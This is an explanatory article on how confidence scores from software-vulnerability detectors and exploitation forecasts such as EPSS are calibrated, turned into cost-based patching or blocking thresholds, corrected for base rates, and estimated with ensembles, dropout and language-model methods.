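# Uncertainty quantification in security decisions based on vulnerability predictions

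## What do security models predict, and what does their confidence mean?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not permit, such as reading other people's data or running code on the machine. Security teams learn of far more flaws than they can repair at once, so they use statistical models to decide where to look first. Depending on the organisation, a person reviews the prediction before deciding or a program acts on it directly. Uncertainty quantification assesses how far such a prediction can be trusted. It covers the number that accompanies a prediction, the ways of checking that number against later outcomes, and the rules for acting on it.

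People use "vulnerability prediction" to mean two things. The first is detection, in which a model takes a piece of code, often a single function, and judges whether it currently contains a security flaw. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested seven such models on Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from two open-source C projects, each labelled "vulnerable" or "clean". A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but proving that a function has no flaw is much harder.

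An exploitation forecast estimates the probability that attackers will use a publicly known flaw within a stated period. Inspecting the code cannot settle whether they will, because that depends on what attackers choose to do and can only be learned by observing what happens. A forecast of 1% therefore means that an attack is unlikely, even though the flaw certainly exists. A detector's score of 90% gives no information about whether anyone will ever attack the function.

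The two predictions also inform different decisions. Teams mostly use detectors before software ships. If a detector flags a programmer's proposed change, the team's tools can block the change until someone examines it, or let it through and open a ticket to track the problem. Teams use forecasts for software that is already running, to decide whether to patch it now or at the next scheduled update, and whether to disconnect a machine from the network if no patch exists.

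Few organisations can patch every vulnerability immediately, so they need forecasts to choose which to fix first. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from two US government agencies, point out that companies must test that each patch doesn't break their other software, and that some fixes must be applied by hand. They cite one study in which companies fixed 16% of their vulnerabilities a month and another in which only 5% of vulnerabilities had ever been seen under attack. Fixing 16% a month would be more than enough if companies could identify the vulnerabilities that attackers use.

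### CVE, CVSS, EPSS and KEV

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of a known vulnerability, for example CVE-2021-44228. Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and other authorised bodies assign these identifiers. A flaw that a detector has just found in unreleased code does not have a CVE.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, but attackers may never target a flaw that scores 9.8. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a reference page from the US standards institute, states that the rating is "not a measure of risk".

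The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the best-known exploitation forecast. It gives a daily estimate, for each CVE, of the probability that someone will observe exploitation within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model produces the estimates, and a special interest group oversees the system. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by the system's makers, reports that the group had more than 170 members. Mell and Spring found the scores built into 111 security products as of January 2025. The fifth version, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced for release on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs.

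The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), records past exploitation and does not predict future exploitation. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and the affected organisation has a clear remedy, usually the vendor's update. A flaw that fails any of these conditions is not listed, so its absence from KEV does not show whether attackers have exploited it.

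*Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, starts from the formula that risk equals likelihood times impact. In this formula, EPSS estimates the likelihood, and CVSS mainly describes the impact, or how bad a successful attack would be. Neither takes account of the organisation's own machines unless someone adds that information, as recent US policy does. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their patching priorities by four factors: whether the machine is exposed to the outside, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Agencies have three days to patch flaws with the worst combination of these factors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

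Interpreting a probability of exploitation requires knowing what counts as "exploited". For KEV, CISA counts attempts as well as successes, so running malicious code against a honeypot (a decoy machine set up to attract attacks) is exploitation even though no real system is harmed. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing code that demonstrates an attack do not count. CERT/CC (2022), the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described EPSS as estimating whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability in practice. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines the estimate more strictly, as the probability that exploitation activity will be *observed*. Mell and Spring explain that the observers are a small number of security-monitoring companies with sensors in their customers' networks. An attack that reaches none of those sensors does not enter the data, so a low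 EPSS score means that these companies are unlikely to record an attack, though one could still occur.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its prediction. It usually looks like a probability, but it may not behave like one.

A typical detector computes a raw score for each label, and a final step called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the model's confidence in each label. If a function's raw scores are 2.2 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "clean", softmax gives "vulnerable" a confidence of e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^0), or 90%. Doubling every raw score the model produces would raise this to about 99% without changing any label or the order in which functions are ranked. Softmax does not guarantee that, on new code, predictions at 99% will be right 99 times in 100. Rathnasuriya and Yang argue that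 in code models the size of the score often reflects how familiar a pattern is, so a vulnerable function written in the style of clean code can be labelled "clean" with high confidence.

Calibration is the property that would justify reading the score as a probability. A model is calibrated if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the predictions it makes at 80%, 80% come true. Rathnasuriya and Yang write the condition as

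Pr(ŷ = y | c(X) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Here X is the piece of code, y its true label, ŷ the label the model predicts, and c(X) the confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to ŷ. A detector that assigns a 20% probability to a flaw therefore predicts "clean" with 80% confidence.

Ranking quality is how well a score separates riskier cases from the rest. It depends only on the order of the scores. One can also rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, which matters when a system has to choose which ones to hand to a person.

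A model can rank functions well without giving accurate probabilities, and the reverse is also possible, as two invented models show. Suppose 30 of 100 functions are vulnerable. The first model gives 50 functions probabilities of being vulnerable between 98.6% and 99.4%, which all round to 99%, and gives the other 50 about 1%. The 30 vulnerable functions rank in the top 30, so a reviewer with time for only 30 functions finds every flaw by starting at the top. If the team instead sets its tools to block anything above 95%, trusting that a score of 99% means one mistake in a hundred, the tools block 50 functions, 20 of them harmless. Only 60% of the blocked functions are vulnerable, although the model gave each a probability of about 99%.

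The second model gives every one of the 100 functions a score of 30%. Exactly 30% of the functions are flawed, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A manager could use the scores to estimate how many flaws the code contains, but they don't help the reviewer decide which functions to check first.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found detectors whose scores were useful for sorting predictions but unsafe to read as probabilities. EPSS publishes both a score and a percentile for each CVE. The score is meant to be a probability, while the percentile shows only where the CVE ranks among all the others. To use invented figures, a flaw with a score of 2% could be at the 90th percentile if most flaws score lower still. Someone who mistook the percentile for the probability would overstate the danger 45-fold. Empirical Security, which develops the model, lists better ranking and better calibration as separate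 improvements in the fifth version. It says that calibration matters especially to organisations that put the scores into quantitative risk models. This makes sense, because multiplying a probability by a sum of money requires an accurate probability, whereas working down a list requires only the right order.

A calibrated score can still be too high for one label and too low for the other, because the condition above averages over both. Suppose a detector makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 50 "vulnerable" and 50 "clean", and 45 of the "vulnerable" predictions and 35 of the "clean" ones are correct. In total, 80 of the 100 are correct, which matches the stated confidence. But 15 of the 50 functions labelled "clean" contain a flaw, while 80% confidence would lead a reader to expect 10.

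### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A model makes a false-safe error, or false negative, when it misses a vulnerable or dangerous case, such as a flawed function. It raises a false alarm, or false positive, when it flags a harmless case.

A forecast produces errors only once someone sets a threshold for acting on it. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company that supplies data to EPSS, gives the example of patching every CVE with a score of 0.5 or higher. A flaw at or above the threshold that nobody goes on to attack is a false alarm, and it was patched earlier than necessary. A flaw below the threshold that attackers do use is a false-safe error. Lowering the threshold reduces false-safe errors but increases false alarms.

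Good calibration does not eliminate these errors. Suppose an organisation has 200 flaws, each with a perfectly calibrated 10% forecast of exploitation, and patches only flaws with forecasts above 50%. It patches none of them and should expect attackers to exploit about 20. Each exploited flaw is a false-safe error of the patching rule, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Calibration lets the organisation estimate the number of these errors in advance and decide whether it is tolerable.

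The expected number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. In Devign, 14,858 of the 27,318 functions are labelled "vulnerable", a base rate of 54%. Base rates for exploitation are far lower. The study that Mell and Spring cite found that 5% of vulnerabilities had ever been seen under attack, so the share under attack in any single month can be no higher. In December 2024, the KEV catalogue held 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs, or 0.5%. Mell and Spring attribute the gap between 5% and 0.5% to the catalogue's narrower focus on systems that matter to the US government and critical infrastructure.

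When vulnerabilities are rare, a detector's flags are much less likely to be correct. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If 540 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, it raises 532 flags, of which 486 are correct. If only 20 are vulnerable, it raises 116 flags, of which 18 are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the probability that a flag is correct falls from 91% to 16%.

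### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and uncertainty that it cannot

A score near 50% can have two different causes. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. For example, a detector trained only on C functions from a video library will be less reliable on a car's control software, whose programmers use their own routines for handling memory. Training it on a few thousand labelled functions from that software would probably help.

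Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case being predicted. Two published flaws can match on every input to the forecast, including product type, severity and the availability of attack code, and attackers may still exploit only one of them the next month. A longer history of similar flaws could establish more firmly that about one in ten is attacked, but it could not identify which one.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model receives. A function that copies data without checking its length is harmless if all the code that calls it has already checked. If a detector receives only the function, more training examples cannot settle whether that check was made, but showing it the calling code may. It is therefore often useful to know whether an uncertain prediction would change with more labelled examples, with more of the program's code, or with nothing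 that anyone can obtain before the decision is due. An ordinary confidence score does not distinguish these cases. Some of the signals that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested are meant to, such as disagreement among several models trained on the same task, which is treated as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

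## Why does confidence matter once a prediction triggers an action?

A person who reads a detector's report can weigh the confidence score against what else they know about the code. An automatic tool instead needs a probability threshold above which it acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed vulnerabilities would each cause.

### From costs to a threshold

Consider a gate that either blocks a proposed change or lets it through. Blocking harmless code is a false alarm and costs C, mostly in programmers' time and delay. Letting vulnerable code through is a miss and costs L, the average loss from attacks and emergency repairs. Blocking vulnerable code adds no cost in this simple model, because someone would have to fix the flaw sooner or later. If p is the probability that the code is vulnerable, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and letting the code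 through has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If a false alarm costs as much as a miss, the threshold is 50%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives an example in which a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, which raises the threshold to 80%. In security a miss often costs far more than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold. With invented costs of C = $1,000 for a false alarm and L = $19,000 for a miss, the threshold is 1,000/20,000, or 5%, so the gate should block even a change that has a 94% chance of being harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same logic to banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

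An organisation pays C to test and install a patch, whether or not attackers would have used the flaw. Leaving the flaw unpatched has an expected cost of pL, where p is the probability that attackers use it and L is the loss if they do. If the patch fully prevents that loss, it is worth installing when p > C/L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) credits this cost model to a 1922 work by Ångström.

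Both formulas follow from Elkan's general rule. The threshold is the amount wasted by acting on a harmless case, divided by the sum of that amount and the amount saved by acting on a dangerous case. The gate wastes C and saves L, so its threshold is C/(C + L). The patch also wastes C but saves only L − C, because the organisation still pays for the patch, so its threshold is C/L. The two thresholds are nearly equal when a miss is very expensive. The costs above give 5% for the gate and 5.3% for the patch, but if L were only $2,000, the thresholds would be 33% and 50%. The patch's threshold doubles if it prevents only half the loss.

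The ratio of L to C also depends on where a detector runs. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability scanners, accepts that missed flaws and false alarms may be about equally harmful while programmers are still writing the code, since too many false alarms make them stop trusting the tool. For software in production, it proposes a measure that gives recall (the share of flaws found) nine times as much weight as precision (the share of flags that are correct).

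### What a wrong probability costs

In both formulas, p is the true probability, but the gate has only the model's score. Suppose the model gives a group of functions a score of 3%, but 10% of them are vulnerable. The score is below the 5% threshold, so the gate lets them through, at an expected loss of 10% × $19,000 = $1,900 each. Blocking them would have had an expected cost of 90% × $1,000 = $900 each. The miscalibrated score therefore adds $1,000 to the expected cost per function.

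*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula. When miscalibration leads to the wrong decision, the extra cost per case is (C + L) times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. Here that is $20,000 × (10% − 5%), or $1,000. If a calibrated score would have led to the same decision, there is no extra cost. The table applies the formula to invented scores.

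| Model's score | True frequency | What the gate does | Better decision | Extra cost per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | lets through | block | $1,000 |
| 3% | 6% | lets through | block | $200 |
| 3% | 4% | lets through | let through | $0 |
| 60% | 10% | blocks | block | $0 |
| 60% | 1% | blocks | let through | $800 |

The errors that matter are those that put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. A score that is wrong by 50 percentage points may do no damage if the case stays on the right side, while an error of 7 points that moves it to the wrong side costs $1,000. The average calibration error over all predictions is therefore a poor guide to the losses from a particular gate.

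A team can also move the threshold instead of correcting the scores. If functions scored at 2% turn out to be vulnerable 5% of the time, the gate should start blocking at 2%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this removes all the loss caused by miscalibration, provided that a higher score never corresponds to a lower true frequency of vulnerability. But moving the threshold saves no work, because finding the right one requires the same outcome data as correcting the scores.

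Neither remedy helps when one score covers cases with very different risks. For example, 100 functions might all score 4%, although 20 of them parse untrusted files and have a 16% chance of being vulnerable, while the other 80 have a 1% chance. On average 4% are vulnerable, so the score is calibrated and the gate lets all 100 through. Blocking the 20 risky ones would have saved $2,200 each, or $44,000 in total. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this error "grouping loss". Removing it requires a model that can distinguish the two groups.

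People can also ruin a forecast's calibration by adjusting it. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* criticises vendors who take an EPSS score, raise or lower it for factors such as a machine's exposure, and still present the result as a probability. For example, a vendor might triple a 2% forecast to 6% because a machine faces the internet. An organisation with a patching threshold of 5% would then patch at once. That is the right decision if exposure triples the risk, but if it only raises the risk to 3%, the organisation has patched too early. Nobody can know which is true without checking the adjusted scores against outcomes. Empirical Security has a commercial interest in this criticism, since it promotes models trained on an organisation's own data as the alternative. The objection is still sound, and it also applies to unchecked adjustments that an organisation makes itself.

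### Why rare flaws produce mostly false alarms

Researchers often test detectors on balanced datasets, in which about half the cases are vulnerable. This makes alarms look more reliable than they are in real code, where vulnerabilities are rarer. For example, if a hypothetical detector finds 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its alarms would be correct on a balanced test set. On 10,000 functions of which 1% are vulnerable, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% would be correct.

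Whether a team should still block on these alarms depends on its costs. With a threshold of 5%, a flag that is right 15% of the time justifies blocking. Letting everything through would cost $1.9 million in misses, whereas blocking the flagged functions would cost $495,000 in false alarms and $190,000 in remaining misses. If a miss cost only $4,000, the threshold would be 20% and blocking would not be justified, because the team would spend $495,000 on false alarms to prevent $360,000 in losses. A manager who assumed that the 95% from the balanced test applied here would block in both cases.

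Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model labels correctly, hides the problem. The detector labels 9,495 of the 10,000 functions correctly, or 95%. A program that called every function clean would be right 99% of the time. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses this example to show how a useless detector can look nearly perfect. Flores and colleagues show that choosing a model by accuracy means assuming that a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful.

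*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the base-rate problem in security. It concerns software that watches a network or its machines for signs of attack. In its hypothetical example, a small installation writes a million log records each day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 are therefore signs of an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a system that caught every one of these records could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

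Axelsson concluded that the usefulness of an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise attacks. He also expected security officers to start ignoring alarms, even when they had time to investigate each one, because studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He had no experiments from intrusion detection to confirm this, and he described his base rates as subjective, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

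The requirement is less extreme for vulnerability detection. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that finds 90% of flaws needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its alarms to be real. That is far easier to achieve than 1 in 100,000, but it is still less than a fifth of the false-alarm rate of the detector in the example above.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The score itself also needs adjusting. If a model has learned from balanced data, a score of 90% means that nine in ten such functions are vulnerable *when half of all functions are*. Elkan proved how to convert it. If p is correct for a population with base rate b, the probability for the same case in a population with base rate b′ is

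p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Lowering the base rate from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 1% (1 to 99) divides the odds for that score by 99, giving 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

With the 5% threshold, a function at 8% is only just worth blocking. By the same formula, a score from the balanced data must reach about 84% before the corrected probability reaches 5%. A team that skipped the correction and blocked every score above 5% would block some functions with only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being vulnerable, spending nearly $1,000 on each to avoid an expected loss of $10.

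The correction assumes that the original score was calibrated on the balanced data and that only the proportions of vulnerable and harmless code have changed, so that each kind still looks as it did in training. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The study covers models that judge commits, the individual changes recorded in a project. Earlier tests had compared commits that introduced a vulnerability with commits that fixed one, in nearly equal numbers. Nguyen and colleagues added all the ordinary commits from the video library FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, more than a million in total. In Linux, 4,614 of 993,704 commits had introduced a known vulnerability, fewer than 1 in 200.

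Nguyen and colleagues measured precision averaged over all levels of recall. For models trained on the balanced data, this average fell from 0.805 to 0.017 on Linux, where a random ordering would score about 0.006. Training on realistic data gave 0.016, and five common techniques for handling imbalance did not solve the problem. Rarity, which Nguyen and colleagues mainly blame, cannot fully explain the drop. The probability that a vulnerable commit scores higher than a harmless one is unaffected by rarity alone, yet for the models trained on balanced data it fell from 0.853 to 0.681, with 0.5 being chance. Ordinary commits must therefore be harder to distinguish from dangerous ones than security fixes are, and adjusting for the base rate cannot correct that. The true figures may be somewhat better, since the study had to count every commit without a known vulnerability as harmless.

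### What automation adds

When a person reviews each flag, a bad probability wastes time, but the reviewer can still reach the right decision by reading the code. When a program acts on the score alone, the same error leads directly to a wrong decision. If a company's gate checks 2,000 functions a year that score 3% but are vulnerable 10% of the time, about 200 vulnerable functions ship, and the company loses $2 million more than it would have by blocking them all. Several human reviewers would probably make different mistakes, but a model with fixed settings typically gives the same code the same score, so a flaw that programmers have copied into 50 places can pass the gate 50 times.

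Confidence also affects whether anyone reviews a prediction. Rathnasuriya and Yang note that automated systems often send low-confidence predictions to experts, so nobody checks the confident errors. Expert review can catch the model's errors only if the model gave them low confidence.

The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. A programmer whose harmless change is blocked will complain the same day, whereas a vulnerable change that passes may cause no trouble for years. A team that adjusts its gate in response to complaints is therefore likely to raise the threshold too far. Automation does have one advantage over Axelsson's weary security officer, because a program applies the same rule to the 585th alarm as to the first.

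### When an ordering is enough

Some teams don't need probabilities. Reviewers who have time for exactly 30 functions a week need only a correct ranking, provided that every missed vulnerability would do about the same harm. Flores and colleagues distinguish such fixed-quota decisions, like allocating a limited number of intensive-care beds, from decisions that can be made independently for each case. For a fixed quota, ranking measures are the right way to compare models, and correcting the probabilities without changing their order has no benefit.

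This stops working when the size of the quota is undecided. A ranking always has a top 30, even in a week when none of the 30 is worth an hour's work, and it cannot show whether another reviewer would be worth hiring. A gate has a related problem because it must pass or block each change as it arrives, before it can be compared with next week's changes.

Knowing which flaws are more likely to be attacked is also not enough to prioritize them when their potential losses differ. Suppose one flaw has a 10% chance of attack and a potential loss of $20,000, while another has a 4% chance and a potential loss of $100,000. Their expected losses are $2,000 and $4,000, so the second flaw should come first. If the second flaw's true chance were 1%, its expected loss would be $1,000 and it should come second. The first flaw is more likely to be attacked in both cases, so a team that knew only the order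 of the probabilities could not choose. Patch queues that mix test machines with payment systems present the same problem. Merging the lists of two detectors also requires a common scale, because a 70% score from one may indicate a lower probability than a 40% score from the other.

If a team has a single gate, and the base rate and the losses from errors are stable, it can rely on a model's ranking and find one good cut-off by trial. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to order cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If the loss from a miss varies between systems, each system needs its own cut-off. To set these cut-offs, the team has to learn how often cases at many different scores turn out to be vulnerable, which amounts to calibrating the model.

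## How is a model's uncertainty measured and corrected?

Calibrating a model means comparing its scores with outcomes, so a team first has to choose a score. The scores that take the least computation come from a single prediction. Others require running the model many times, or training several models, to see how much the predictions vary.

### Scores from a single prediction

The simplest score is the highest class probability. If a detector gives "vulnerable" 0.7 and "clean" 0.3, its confidence is 0.7. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, here 0.4. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the labels:

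H = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x), summed over the labels y.

With two labels, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. The prediction at 0.7 has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

These scores require no extra model runs, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. For a detector with two labels, all three scores rank functions in the same order, because the margin is twice the highest probability minus one, and entropy falls whenever the highest probability rises. The rankings can differ only when there are more than two labels. For example, a model that distinguishes four kinds of defect might give one function the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and another 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The highest probability is the same for both. The first prediction is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.33), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.79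 bits against 1).

A vulnerable function that the model labels "clean" with 0.99 confidence looks safe on all of these scores. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) also points out that entropy alone cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Several predictions for the same code

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a neural network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. Each run then uses a slightly different network. After S runs that give probabilities p₁ to p_S, their mean p̄ is the prediction, and their variance,

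(1/S) Σ (p_s − p̄)²,

measures the uncertainty. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, works on any network that already uses dropout in training, but it multiplies the cost of each prediction. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical AI safety methods, puts the increase at 20 to 100 times. Restricting dropout to the last layer avoids most of the repeated computation, though Gillis and Trappenberg report that it recovers only part of the benefit.

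The networks in these runs are all variants of one trained network, so they tend to share its mistakes. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested Monte Carlo dropout on simple curve-fitting problems with a gap in the training data. Two Bayesian benchmark methods gave wider error bands inside the gap and beyond the edges of the data, where there was less evidence, but the band from Monte Carlo dropout stayed about equally wide everywhere. The problems had only one or two input variables, so the result may not carry over to code. It is still a reason not to assume that Monte Carlo dropout will show more uncertainty when a function is unlike anything in the training data.

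When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did grow in the gap. A deep ensemble relies on this effect by averaging the predictions of M networks, each trained separately from different random weights. Training, storage and prediction all take M times the resources of a single network. Five networks are common, and each additional one helps less. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard because they have done best in several independent benchmarks, particularly on data unlike the training data. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

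Methods that approximate an ensemble with less compute often lose the disagreement between members that makes an ensemble useful. In BatchEnsemble, for instance, the members share one set of weights with small individual adjustments, and they end up nearly identical. Even separately trained networks learn from the same labels. If those labels consistently mark code with one kind of flaw as clean, the networks will probably all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

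### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

Mutual information measures how much of an ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement between its members. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

Suppose five models give one function probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 of being vulnerable, and all give a second function 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 for both functions, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit. For the first function, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits and the prediction of 0.5 has 1 bit, so the average is 0.575 bits. Subtracting that from the total entropy gives a mutual information of about 0.42 bits. For the second function, the average entropy is 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

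Uncertainty about the first function is usually interpreted as largely epistemic, so more labelled examples might resolve it. All five models give the second function a probability near 50%, perhaps because whether it is vulnerable depends on calling code that none of them receives. An ensemble's average probability alone would not distinguish the two cases.

Treating mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty has problems. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when a learner knows nothing. But if every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models predict 0 and half predict 1, even though such an ensemble gives no weight to the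 probabilities in between. Wimmer and colleagues also show that average entropy does not isolate aleatoric uncertainty, because it is computed from the same imperfect models. With only five or ten models, the estimate is also coarse.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead, which avoids some of these objections. For two labels, the total variance p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p_m(1 − p_m) plus the variance of the p_m, which measures disagreement. In the example, the total is 0.25 for both functions, but disagreement accounts for 0.128 of it in the first and none in the second. Changing the formula may not be enough, though. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the cases themselves are ambiguous, as functions often are without their calling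 code.

### Scores from language models

A language model can act as a detector by answering a question about code. It writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer is a single token, its probability serves as the confidence score, as in an ordinary classifier. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but the product shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the L tokens:

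perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p_i).

It is 1.11 for an answer of any length whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation if the model's provider reveals them, but they measure confidence in a particular wording. A model divides its probability between "buffer overflow" and "write past the end of the buffer", even when both describe the same flaw. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) summarises evidence that these probabilities are fairly well calibrated after a model's initial training on text, but that step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning both damage this calibration.

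A second approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers report the same overflow and three report no vulnerability, the agreement is 70%. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the groups and gives 0.88 bits here. The method requires ten full answers and a way to decide which ones mean the same thing. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

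Analysts can also ask the model to state its confidence. This adds only a few tokens and works even if the provider hides the model's output probabilities. But a stated "90%" is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing ensures that 90% of such answers are correct. If the model answers "likely", analysts must measure how often its "likely" answers are correct before they can apply a threshold to them.

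*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods, including hybrids that combine token probabilities with agreement, on five language models. The questions were about general knowledge, not code. The researchers rewrote each question to have one correct answer, several acceptable answers, or too little context to answer. They rejected up to 75% of a model's responses, most uncertain first, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. The score is 1 for a perfect order of rejection and 0 for a random one.

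Stated confidence scored 0.611 on questions with one correct answer, second only to a hybrid method at 0.644. On questions with several acceptable answers, its score fell to 0.262, the largest drop of any method, while semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. All 16 methods also did worse when the test included questions with missing context. A request to "name a vulnerability in this file" has several acceptable answers if the file contains five vulnerabilities. Ten sampled answers might name different flaws and all be correct, but their disagreement would look like uncertainty.

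### Correcting scores after training

Correction after training changes only how the model's output is converted into a probability. It requires a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. For a detector with two labels, the conversion starts from the logit z, which is the raw score for "vulnerable" minus the raw score for "clean". The model's probability of "vulnerable" is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

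Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T. A logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98. At T = 2 the logit becomes 2 and the probability 0.88. Temperatures above 1 pull predictions towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 or 1. The best temperature is the one that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p_T(y_i|x_i)

over the n cases in the calibration set, where p_T(y_i|x_i) is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the true label. The logarithm makes confident errors very expensive, so an overconfident model ends up with a temperature above 1.

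*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling. For one image classifier, the method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. The paper tested the method on images and documents. On a news dataset where the gap was already below one point, temperature scaling made it slightly larger.

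Temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model happens to make no errors on that set, the best temperature is zero, and the corrected model assigns every prediction a probability of 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Temperature scaling also cannot move a prediction from one side of 0.5 to the other, because zero divided by any temperature is still zero. A detector that learned from balanced data and now meets a base rate of 1% needs exactly such a shift. Platt scaling allows it by fitting two numbers, a and b, to the same kind of calibration set:

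corrected probability = σ(az + b).

Elkan's base-rate correction is the special case in which a = 1 and the two base rates determine b (−4.6 for a move from 50% to 1%). Platt scaling estimates a and b from outcomes, so it can correct overconfidence as well as the base rate. Its weakness is that it assumes the true frequencies follow a smooth S-shaped curve.

Isotonic regression drops that assumption. It finds the non-decreasing step function f that minimises Σ (f(p_i) − y_i)², where y_i is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a clean one. Suppose a calibration set contains 100 functions at each of three scores, and 20% of the functions are vulnerable at 0.6, 40% at 0.7 and 30% at 0.8. Because the rate falls from 0.7 to 0.8, isotonic regression merges those two scores and assigns 35% to both. The method can fit almost any rising pattern, but with few cases it will also fit noise in the sample.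 Merging scores also removes any ranking between them.

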